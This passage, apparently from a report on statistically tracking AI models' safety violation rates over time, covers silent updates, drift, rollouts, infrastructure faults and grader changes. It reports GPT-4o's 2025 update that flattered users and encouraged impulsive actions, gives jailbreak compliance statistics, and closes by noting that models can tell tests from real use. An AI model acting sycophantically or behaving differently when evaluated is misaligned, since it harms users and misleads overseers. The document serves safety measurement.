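The results contain three sudden, lasting steps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last has a known cause. The researchers were using OpenAI's general-purpose name for GPT-4o, and OpenAI switched that name from the May version to the August version on 2 or 3 October. The October step appeared only in GPT-4o's results, as expected.

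The step on 3 September is harder to explain. It affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, two competing companies. Cen and colleagues don't identify a cause, but a change in their own measuring system is a plausible one. This is an inference from details in the paper:

- At least two of the Claude models had dated version names, which are supposed to keep pointing to the same model.
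- The study's queries to Perplexity, an AI search company, switched to a differently named model on about the same day, so at least one part of the setup changed then.
- GPT-4o's answers shifted when it had no internet access but not when the researchers gave it a search tool, and the two versions used different querying software.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was queried through the same software as the other offline models and showed no step, although the day-to-day variation in its answers could have obscured a small one. The step was also prominent for only some types of question, which a fault in the querying software wouldn't obviously cause.

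The study contains a clearer example of a measurement problem. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens. In mid-October, GPT-4o's answers with the search tool shifted suddenly, and around the same time more of them were incomplete. Cen and colleagues think the cut-off may have caused the shift.

A lasting change in wording can also leave a safety metric unchanged. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by saying it wasn't possible to predict them accurately. Afterwards it typically apologised and said it couldn't predict the result with any certainty. A grader that recorded only whether the model refused would have scored both answers the same.

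Between the steps, answers fluctuated irregularly even though Cen and colleagues had set the offline models' temperature to zero. The fluctuations were larger for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers couldn't identify the source, but near-ties between tokens would produce this pattern. If a small difference in hardware or batch size changes which token the model picks early in an answer, the rest of the answer can change too.

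### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions

The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked 100 sensitive questions that a model isn't supposed to answer directly, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows how often the models answered directly.

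| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much more cautious, while GPT-3.5 answered more of the plain questions. The evidence for GPT-3.5's change is weak. If the two sets of answers were independent, the test statistic T would be about 2.0 for GPT-3.5's rise on plain questions, well below the critical value of 5 in the running example, and about 6.0 for GPT-4's fall on the same questions.

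The result that got most of the attention, reported in the first version of the paper, was that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that every number in the test was prime. When they tested 500 numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not, since neither version was really checking for factors.

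Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes to their own test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The two teams used different non-primes, which may explain part of their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't succeed by noticing that a number was even.

They also criticised the programming test, which checked only whether a model's output would run without edits. GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%.

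The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less for a violation rate, which measures behaviour by definition. But the dispute shows how much the size, and even the direction, of a measured change can depend on the prompts and the scoring method.

The comparison also provides little evidence about silent updates, because OpenAI had published both versions under separate names and testers could choose between them. And two measurements three months apart can't show whether a model changed all at once or in many small steps.

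### Updates that providers later explained

Updates seem to be more frequent under general-purpose names and in chat products than at the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months, about one every two months. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Providers often announce such updates, but the announcements may not help a safety tester. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of them disclose which dated model version the chatbot uses.

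OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree with users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could raise safety concerns. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

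OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users got the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. During the release and the restoration, different users were probably getting different versions at the same time.

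A tester sending 200 prompts a day would have collected at most about 600 responses between the end of the release and the change to the system prompt. In the running example, T needs about 630 responses to reach 5 after a rise from 2% to 4%, so a doubling of that size would probably have ended before the tester detected it. Later estimates would have changed little, because three days at 4% raise the average of a 60-day record at 2% by only 0.1 percentage points, but users would still have received more bad responses during those three days.

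The tester would also have needed to measure sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it, and the other evaluations of the update generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial had liked it.

Other unannounced changes have affected only the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

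A case from 2026 shows how several changes can overlap. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, and Anthropic explained this change in a message inside the product. The second contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The third added an instruction to keep answers short. The table shows when each change was active for Claude Opus 4.6.

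| Period in 2026 | Active changes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Less reasoning | 22 days |
| 26 March–7 April | Less reasoning, deletion bug | 12 days |
| 7–10 April | Deletion bug | 3 days |
| 10–16 April | None | 6 days |
| 16–20 April | Instruction to be brief | 4 days |

The product's configuration changed six times in 47 days. On 19 April, the longest stretch of data from the current configuration was about three days. Each change affected a different share of users, so the combined effect looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, its staff found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problems. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one test.

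Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files from real work and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but it describes largely the same symptoms.

Standard safety testing would probably have missed the deletion bug. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and testers normally send each prompt in a new conversation. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside testers usually reach a model.

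## What happens when the model's behaviour has no clean break?

The window procedure works best when a single date separates two constant rates, but some changes have no such date. A violation rate can creep up over weeks, a provider can move users to a new version a few at a time, a fault can come and go, and a provider can restore a version it had replaced. The procedure still returns an average in these cases, but it may be far from today's rate or describe very few users.

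### Gradual drift

Suppose the violation rate rises by the same amount, Δ, every day. The data in a k-day window are about k/2 days old on average, so the window's average lags behind today's rate by about Δk/2. If v is the variance of a single day's average, the expected squared error is roughly

(Δk/2)² + v/k

The first term grows with the window and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when

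k = (2v)^(1/3) × Δ^(−2/3)

If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is therefore four times as long and the error is halved. Han and colleagues give the same rule for a mean that moves by at most Δ per period. The best window is of order Δ^(−2/3) and its error is of order Δ^(1/3). No method can achieve a better order of error, and theirs achieves this one without needing Δ as an input.

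Suppose the rate has climbed by 0.05 percentage points a day for 60 days, from about 1% to 4% today, and the tester sends 200 prompts a day. Then v = 0.04 × 0.96/200 = 0.000192 and Δ = 0.0005, so the formula gives a best window of 11.5 days. The table shows calculated figures for several windows, assuming the tester fixed each one in advance. The last column uses a normal approximation.

| Window | Expected estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
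|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.000% | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 95% |
| 4 days | 3.925% | −0.075 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 95% |
| 8 days | 3.825% | −0.175 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 93% |
| 12 days | 3.725% | −0.275 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 89% |
| 16 days | 3.625% | −0.375 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 79% |
| 32 days | 3.225% | −0.775 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6% |
| 60 days | 2.525% | −1.475 | 0.14 | 1.48 | 0% |

With doubling windows and a critical value of 5, the local change-point procedure usually keeps 16 days. If the counts equal their expected values, the largest T is 0.2 for the 8-day window, 1.6 for the 16-day window and 14.0 for the 32-day window, so the procedure rejects only the 32-day window. Random variation changes the outcome in roughly one run in ten, usually by stopping the procedure at 8 days.

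The rejection is strongest at the day-32 split, where T is largest, but nothing happened 32 days ago, so searching the provider's release notes for that date would not explain the result. When a rate rises in a straight line, the gap between the recent and older averages is the same wherever the split falls, so T is largest where the two parts are about equal in size.

The estimate itself is still good, with a typical error of 0.50 points, compared with 0.47 for the best window and 1.39 for today's data alone. Spokoiny shows why the procedure can cope with smooth change. When the rate drifts, the modeling bias grows with the cube of the window's length, so it rises sharply between a good window and a bad one. Here it is about 0.85 for 16 days and 7.5 for 32. The method of Han and colleagues does worse in this example, despite its optimal order. With the theorem's cautious settings, it would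 keep all 60 days and report about 2.5%.

The confidence interval is less reliable. The 16-day window's interval is centred more than one standard error below today's rate, so it contains that rate only 79% of the time. Faster drift can reduce this coverage further. At 0.08 points a day, the 16-day window still passes its test about half the time, and coverage is about 53%.

Sending more prompts doesn't solve this. At the best window length, the squared bias is half the variance, however fast the behaviour drifts and however many prompts the tester sends. More prompts shorten the best window and improve the estimate, but a nominal 95% interval still contains the true value only about 89% of the time. This is an example of a general result that it can be possible to adapt an estimate to an unknown history without being able to adapt its confidence interval.

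### Staged rollouts

A provider can release a new version to a small share of users and then increase the share. After the Claude Code problems of March and April 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (time for a change to run before it reaches more users) for any change that might make its models less capable.

If a share s of requests goes to the new version, and the provider assigns requests at random, a tester measures a mixture:

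p = (1 − s) × p_old + s × p_new

Suppose the old version has a violation rate of 2%, the new one has 4%, and the new version's share of requests grows by ten percentage points a day until it reaches 100% on day 10. On that day, T is still no higher than 3.8, so the procedure keeps 32 days of data and gives an estimate of 2.34%, although the true rate is now 4%. Two days later, T passes 5 and the estimate jumps to 3.6%, based on an 8-day window that still includes part of the rollout.

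The procedure needed five days to detect the same update when it reached everyone at once. Staging the release doesn't reduce the harm done before an outside tester notices, because by the twelfth day the new version has answered as many requests as it would in seven and a half days of full release. The provider is in a much better position because it knows which version answered each request and can compare the two versions on the same day.

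Until the rollout is complete, the average rate differs from the rate of either model. On the fifth day the average is 3%, but half of all requests go to a model with a rate of 2% and half to one with a rate of 4%.

If the provider instead moves whole accounts to the new version, a tester with one account sees a clean jump on the day that account moves, and the procedure works as designed. But the estimate applies only to accounts on the same version. A tester whose account moved on the first day would soon report 4% while most users still had the old model, and one whose account moved last would still report 2% when nearly everyone else had the new one. Testing from several accounts would reveal the difference.

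### Faults that come and go

Suppose the violation rate is normally 2%, and a fault doubles it for three days. The procedure keeps 32 days of data and reports 2.19% whether the fault ended five days ago or began three days ago and is still active. That estimate is slightly too high if the fault has ended, but 1.8 percentage points too low if it is still active. The tester can't tell which is true from the reported rate, because both windows contain the same number of normal and faulty days.

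A fault that comes and goes quickly may never trigger a rejection. If the rate alternates daily between 2% and 4%, the recent and older parts of every comparison have almost the same average. The procedure keeps 32 days and reports 3%, with a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 3.4%. That interval is good only for the average rate over the month, and it excludes the true rate on every day of the record.

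Theoretical guarantees are weak here because they have to allow for the worst arrangement of good and bad days. If the rate alternates daily between two values 2 points apart, the actual bias of the 32-day average is 1 point. Han and colleagues' measure of bias, the largest gap from today's rate, is 2 points for every window longer than a day. Mazzetto and Upfal also discuss a looser bound that adds up all the changes from one period to the next, which total 62 points over the 32 days.

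### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

The best-documented case combines several of these patterns. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made this misrouting far more common, and it peaked at 16% of the model's requests on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) specifies that the 16% applies to the worst single hour.

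Two more faults began on 25 August, both on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; routing fixed on 4 September, rollout of the fix complete by 18 September | Mainly Anthropic's own service; at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| Unlikely tokens given high probability, such as Thai characters in English text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models; to 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |
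| Most probable token sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | From 25 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |

None of this was public when it began. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the misrouting began, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). The record dates the third fault from 26 August to 5 September for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, though Anthropic's own accounts of the dates differ by a day.

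Anthropic didn't publish violation rates for the affected requests, so this example uses invented ones to estimate how long an outside tester would have needed to detect the problem. Suppose misrouted requests had a violation rate of 10% and all others 2%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average violation rate would rise by 0.064 percentage points, and T would take about 480,000 responses to reach 5, or more than six years at 200 a day. Even if every misrouted response had broken the policy, detection would have taken about 18 days.

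At the 16% peak, the average would be 3.28%, and detection would take about seven days. The heavier misrouting lasted only six days, from 29 August to 4 September, and was below its peak for nearly all of that time. So the tester would probably have missed it, and most of the affected data would have stayed in the window after the fix.

Almost no user would have faced the average violation rate of 3.28%, either. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. With the invented rates, a user in an unaffected conversation would have faced a violation rate of 2%, while a user stuck on the wrong servers would have faced 10%.

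Sticky routing can also make the standard error too small. If all 200 of a tester's daily prompts went to the same type of server as the first, the day's expected rate would have an 84% chance of being 2% and a 16% chance of being 10%. The daily average would then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, but the usual formula gives 1.3. A tester who starts a new conversation for every prompt may avoid this problem, but will learn little about users who spend a long conversation on a faulty server.

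The results would also have depended on which service the tester used. A tester who reached Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would have found almost no sign of a problem, while one who used Anthropic's own service might have been affected by all three faults. Pooling both sets of results would have given an average that depended on the share of prompts sent through each service.

Anthropic itself had difficulty understanding the faults. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't capture the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. With the third fault, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change. It has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

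In the 2026 case, the mixture included Anthropic's own staff, some of whom used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features instead of the public one. An unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic says both were part of why it struggled to reproduce the bug, and that more of its staff will now use the exact public version.

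Faults of this kind are common in the software that runs language models. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 silent errors, which degrade a model's output without crashing the software. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. In others, identical inputs gave different results under different configurations. About a quarter of the errors came from kernels, the specialised low-level code that carries out a model's calculations. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of hardware may therefore offer, under one name, versions that behave slightly differently.

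A tester can't remove the mixture, but can measure more of it by spreading prompts across accounts, platforms and times of day. If the tester knows which route each prompt took, they can run the window procedure on each route separately. Sending every prompt from one account at the same hour gives a cleaner record, but it may represent only part of the service.

### Returning to an earlier version

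Providers sometimes undo an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Data from before the update then become relevant again, but the window procedure can't use them without also including the data in between.

Suppose that, in a 60-day record, the original version runs for 30 days at a violation rate of 2%, a replacement runs for 20 days at 4%, and the provider then restores the original for the last 10 days. Using expected counts, T is 3.4 for the 8-day window and 7.9 for the 16-day window. The procedure keeps 8 days and reports 2%, with a standard error of 0.35 points. Adding the first 30 days would reduce the standard error to 0.16 points, but every candidate window ends today, so any window that reaches those days also includes all 20 days of the replacement.

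When a model returns to an earlier safety level, the procedure treats that level as new. This loses the most usable data when the version in between ran long enough for the procedure to detect it. After a three-day fault, by contrast, the 32-day window includes both the bad days and the good days before them.

Past data can also be chosen by its similarity to the present instead of its age. Mazzetto and Upfal describe earlier work that does this, but it requires several observations from each period. The algorithm estimates how far each past distribution is from today's and gives more weight to the closer ones. A tester with 200 responses a day meets the requirement, but a single day's results are too noisy to distinguish a rate of 4% reliably from one of 2%.

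Comparing longer stretches helps, but not enough. The difference between the averages of the last 8 days and the first 30 has a standard error of 0.39 points, so a test at the 5% level would miss a true difference of 0.77 points about half the time. Pooling the two stretches improves the estimate only if the restored version's rate is within about 0.4 points of the original's, and the violation data can't confirm that. Searching the record for the stretch that looks most like the last 8 days also risks circularity, because it tends to find one that shares those days' random error.

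Matching therefore requires separate evidence that the same version has returned. The provider may say so, or the tester may have stored a fingerprint of the model for each period. Chauvin and colleagues compare log probabilities from one day to the next, and a tester could use them as a fingerprint by comparing today's values with those from months ago. A match would support reusing the old data if the prompts and grader had also stayed the same, although it wouldn't rule out a change in an output filter.

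Even an announced fix may not restore the earlier behaviour exactly. To repair the third fault of 2025, Anthropic undid the faulty change and also replaced an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one. The company warned that the new method might give slightly different results. Data from before 25 August would therefore describe a system similar but not identical to the repaired one.

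## What happens when the evaluation changes and the model does not?

A provider can leave a model untouched and the measured violation rate can still jump, because the rate also depends on which prompts the tester sends and how the grader scores the answers. For a test that draws its prompts at random,

measured rate = Σ w(x) × m(y | x) × g(x, y)

The sum covers every possible prompt x and response y. Here w(x) is prompt x's share of the test, m(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and g(x, y) is the probability that the grader marks that answer as a violation. A change in any of the three can double the measured rate. The figures below are invented, and the first row assumes a violation rate of 1% on ordinary prompts and 11% on attacks.

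| What changes | Before | After | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10% are attacks | 30% are attacks | 2.0% to 4.0% |
| Model | 2% of responses break the policy | 4% do | 2.0% to 4.0% |
| Grader | No mistakes | Also flags 2% of harmless responses | 2.0% to 3.96% |

If any of these changes happened ten days ago in the running example, T would be about 10 and the procedure would discard the older data. But the tester needs to discard data only when the model changes. If the prompts changed, the tester can reweight the old results, and if the grader changed, the tester can rescore the old responses.

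### Changes in the prompts

Xie lists shifting prompts, new user populations and adversarial use among the reasons a deployed system's scores can drift, but gives no measurements. The effect could be large. If difficult prompts with a 3% violation rate grew from 0% to 1% of traffic, OpenAI's estimate of 0.0466% for harassment would rise to about 0.076%, an increase of more than 60% with no change to the model.

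Revising a test set can have an even larger effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, fully complied in 5.9% of its responses. About 13% of the requests were for copyrighted text, and Larsen reports a 46% compliance rate for those. A tester could reasonably decide that copyright isn't a safety matter and drop those requests, which would remove most of the measured compliance.

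New attack prompts can affect the grader as well as the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated safety graders with 6,442 human-verified samples and finds that, on adversarial tests, the graders do only slightly better than chance on average. A new attack may therefore raise the measured rate by producing harmless responses that the grader marks as harmful.

### Changes in the grader

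Two graders can give very different rates for the same responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applies eight graders to 1,040 saved responses from two Llama models under an automated attack. Human labellers judged 48 of them successful attacks. The rates in the table are calculated from the errors reported for four of the graders.

| Grader | Successes missed | Other responses flagged | Measured rate |
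|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |

A tester who switched from the HarmBench classifier to Llama Guard 3 would see the rate double, and T would reach 5 after about 410 responses, or two days of testing. A plausible rate doesn't prove that a grader works. OpenAI Moderation found 13 of the 48 successes, even though its rate is only one point above the human rate.

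The measured violation rate also depends on the rule for turning scores into violations. With one grader that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted as a violation.

The most awkward case for a tester is a grader that is itself a language model behind an endpoint, because its provider can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of replacing one Gemini model with another as grader. Average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of nine quality scales, each running from 0 to 1. Keeping the same model but giving it stricter instructions lowered most scores, by as much as 0.23. These scales cover qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, so the numbers don't carry over to violation rates, but changing the grader or its instructions can also shift a measured violation rate when the tested model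 hasn't changed.

Newer graders aren't reliably stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma version seemed stricter, but the evidence was weak. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific justification for each one. It didn't fail this way on code, so a grader that works on one kind of material needs a separate check on another.

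Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the tester can recalibrate them. If the order of the items has changed, no conversion formula can recover the new scores from the old ones, and the tester must rescore the items. If the grader no longer distinguishes between items, the tester shouldn't use it. This last failure is especially dangerous for a window procedure, because a safety grader that marked nearly every response as harmless would produce a very stable record, and the procedure would choose a long window.

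### Telling a grader change from a model change

Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of responses with human scores, called anchors, and have the current grader rescore a few of them regularly. The responses and human scores never change, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores shifts, the grader must have changed.

Li uses a betting scheme to decide when a shift is real. Starting with a stake of 1, Li bets at each rescoring that the gap has moved in a particular direction, and a hundredfold gain raises an alarm. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows that much is at most 1 in 100. Li keeps a separate stake for each of two directions on five scales, so the chance of a false alarm from any of the ten is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised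 a false alarm in 75% of simulated records without a change.

A second detector monitors the product's scores. If both detectors raise alarms, Li attributes them to the grader unless the anchor alarm came much later. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new responses, this method detected the Gemini change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the second detector responds only to falls in quality. The stricter instructions were a harder test because they made the product look worse. Li's rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries.

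The method needs enough anchors. In simulations with 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 responses, the product alarm usually went off first after a large change in the grader, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

A violation metric also needs carefully chosen anchors. At a violation rate of 2%, 200 randomly chosen responses would include only about four violations, too few to show whether the grader had begun to miss them. Borderline responses make more useful anchors. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all the disagreement between graders came from 112 of the 1,040 responses.

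### Responses that are not independent

The standard test can also find breaks when the prompts, the model and the grader stay the same. Its critical values assume independent responses, but responses from the same day may share server conditions. Later turns in a conversation depend on earlier ones, and one user may send many similar requests. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that shared conditions can make error estimates too optimistic.

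Statisticians call the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an average the design effect. If responses come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that 200 responses a day carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. The design effect is then 4, and ρ is 3/199, or about 0.015. At an average violation rate of 2%, even a ρ this small means that each day's underlying rate typically differs from the average by about 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of a day's result doubles from 1 percentage point to 2.

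T is then about four times too large on average when nothing has changed. The chance that it exceeds 5 at any given split rises from 0.16% to about 11%. The running example includes five splits (2 days against the 2 before, 4 against 4, and so on) that give almost independent results. These five alone would produce at least one false alarm in about 45% of stable records.

Multiplying the critical values by four restores the original false-alarm rate but makes detection four times slower. When the old record is long, T would take about 13 days to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, instead of about three.

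How the tester can avoid this delay depends on why the responses are correlated. If they are correlated because they were collected on the same day, sending more prompts that day barely helps. With ρ still at 0.015, 400 responses give as much information as 57 independent ones, and no number of responses gives more than 66 would. If the 200 responses instead come from 20 conversations of ten turns each, with a correlation of one-third within a conversation, they are again equivalent to 50 independent responses, but the tester can increase that number by starting more conversations and taking fewer responses from each.

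### Slow correlation and real breaks

The design effect describes dependence within a group, but results from different days can also be correlated. This correlation usually fades quickly. In a series with long memory, it fades so slowly that the correlations have an infinite sum. The correlation between results k days apart then shrinks in proportion to k^(2d − 1), where d is between 0 and ½, and the standard error of an n-day average shrinks in proportion to n^(d − ½). With d = 0.2, four times as much data reduces the error by about a third rather than by half.

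A series with long memory can stay above its average for a long time and then below it, which looks like repeated breaks. Krämer and Sibbertsen (2002), in *Testing for Structural Changes in the Presence of Long Memory*, simulated 200 observations with a long-memory parameter of d = 0.2 and no change. A common test for breaks, which should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, did so about 50% of the time. They also prove that the false-alarm rate approaches 100% as the record grows, so collecting more data makes the problem worse.

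Real breaks can also look like long memory. *Non-stationarities in financial time series* (Mikosch and Starica, 2004) shows that changes in the underlying variance could explain the apparent long memory of financial volatility. Their *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?* compares two published analyses of weekly New York Stock Exchange returns from 1962 to 1987. Under a model with a constant long-run level of volatility, an estimated 96% of a shock to volatility carried over from one week to the next, so 12% would remain after a year. Under a model that allowed the level to shift, the estimate was 40%, so less than 3% would remain after four weeks.

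In the running example, ignoring sampling error, the ten high days at the end of the record produce a correlation of about 0.29 between results one day apart and 0.16 between results five days apart, even though no day's result influences another's. The correlations arise because days on the same side of the update tend to fall on the same side of the overall average. A tester who mistook them for dependence and raised the critical values to compensate might miss the update that caused them.

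*On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (Berkes, Horváth and colleagues, 2006) proposes a test to distinguish long memory from real breaks in the mean. The test splits the record at the most likely break and looks for further breaks in each part, using a variance estimate that allows for short-term correlation. If there was only one real break, both parts should look stable, but with long memory both keep showing apparent breaks. The test relies on large-sample theory and requires a limit on the number of real breaks, so 60 daily results are unlikely to settle the question. *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (Diebold and Inoue, 2001) shows that long memory is easy to confuse with regime switching, even in very long records, if the switches are rare enough.

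Whether a series has a real break or only long memory matters less for estimating today's rate than for explaining it. Berkes and colleagues note that using only the data since the last apparent break may be sensible for short-term forecasts, even if the series has long memory. But if it does, the apparent break is poor evidence that the provider changed anything, and the usual confidence interval is too narrow. The irregular variation between the steps in the 2024 election study could have caused a window procedure to make these errors.

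### Reusing the same prompts

A tester who sends the same prompts every day can compare each prompt's results with its own earlier results, so differences between prompts cancel out. Let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i produces a violation. If the tester sends n prompts once each, and the answers are independent, the variance of the average is

[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(pᵢ)]/n

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ and Var(pᵢ) is their variance. The first term is the usual formula, and the second is the part that pairing removes. In the extreme case, 4 of 200 prompts always produce a violation and the rest never do. The daily result is then always exactly 2%, and a single new violation shows that something has changed.

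Real models fall between this extreme and complete randomness. Larsen sent every prompt to each model 20 times, using four temperature settings and five random seeds, and a grader classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got more than one classification across the 20 responses. Even at temperature 0, 5–12% did, though for one model at least 9 of the 81 prompts that varied at this setting did so only because of grader noise. Most prompts gave consistent results, which is when pairing helps most. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

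However, the result describes only those prompts. In the extreme case above, when the 2% is used as an estimate for all prompts of that kind, its standard error stays at about one percentage point no matter how long the testing continues.

Reused prompts can also leak into training data, and a provider that trains on them may lower the violation rate on those prompts alone. A tester can check for this by sending some fixed prompts and some fresh ones each day. If the rate falls on the fixed prompts but not on the fresh ones, a leak is likely the cause.

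### How well the repairs work

Freezing the prompts and the grader removes two sources of change. To freeze a grader, the tester has to run a saved copy of an open-weight model, since the model behind someone else's endpoint can change while its name stays the same. But even a frozen grader can come to agree less with human judgement as the cases it grades change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". An update that gives the tested model a new writing style could cause this, and the grader's new errors would look like a change in safety.

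Rescoring old responses with the current grader puts the whole record on one scale. If the tester has kept all 12,000 responses in the running example, rescoring them would cost about $19 at the price in Li's study, about 0.16 cents per response. Rescoring prevents a grader update from creating a break in the record, but it can't make a bad grader accurate, so the tester still needs some human labels.

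For dependent data, the tester can set critical values by block resampling: cutting the record into blocks of consecutive days, drawing blocks at random to build many artificial records, and recalculating the largest T in each. The artificial records preserve the dependence within blocks, but they also preserve part of any real change, and longer blocks preserve more of both. In the running example, one-day blocks would raise a critical value of 5 to about 7.4, which the T of 10.05 at the update would still exceed. Five-day blocks would raise it to about 17 and hide the update. The tester should therefore take the blocks from a period that other evidence shows was stable. The blocks can also come from the record of a control model, which is a saved open-weight model that the tester runs through the same prompts and grader every day. Silent updates can't affect the control's results, but the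 control won't reproduce variation in the provider's own servers.

Weighting corrects for a changed mix of prompts. The tester estimates the violation rate separately for each type of prompt and averages the results using fixed shares. In the invented example at the start of this section, giving attacks a fixed weight of 10% keeps the rate at 2% when their share of the test rises to 30%. The weighted estimate becomes noisier when an important type is rare. If only 20 of 1,000 prompts were attacks, its standard error would be 0.76 percentage points, compared with 0.43 if 100 were. Fixed weights also can't account for a type of attack that didn't exist when the tester chose them. If real users have started sending more attacks, they now receive more harmful responses, and the rise in the unweighted rate is genuine. The tester therefore still needs the unweighted rate to estimate how often violations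 occur, even when using the weighted rate to check whether the model changed.

### Does a stable test score mean stable behaviour in use?

All these repairs make test results comparable with earlier ones, but they don't show that the model behaves the same way with real users. There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use.

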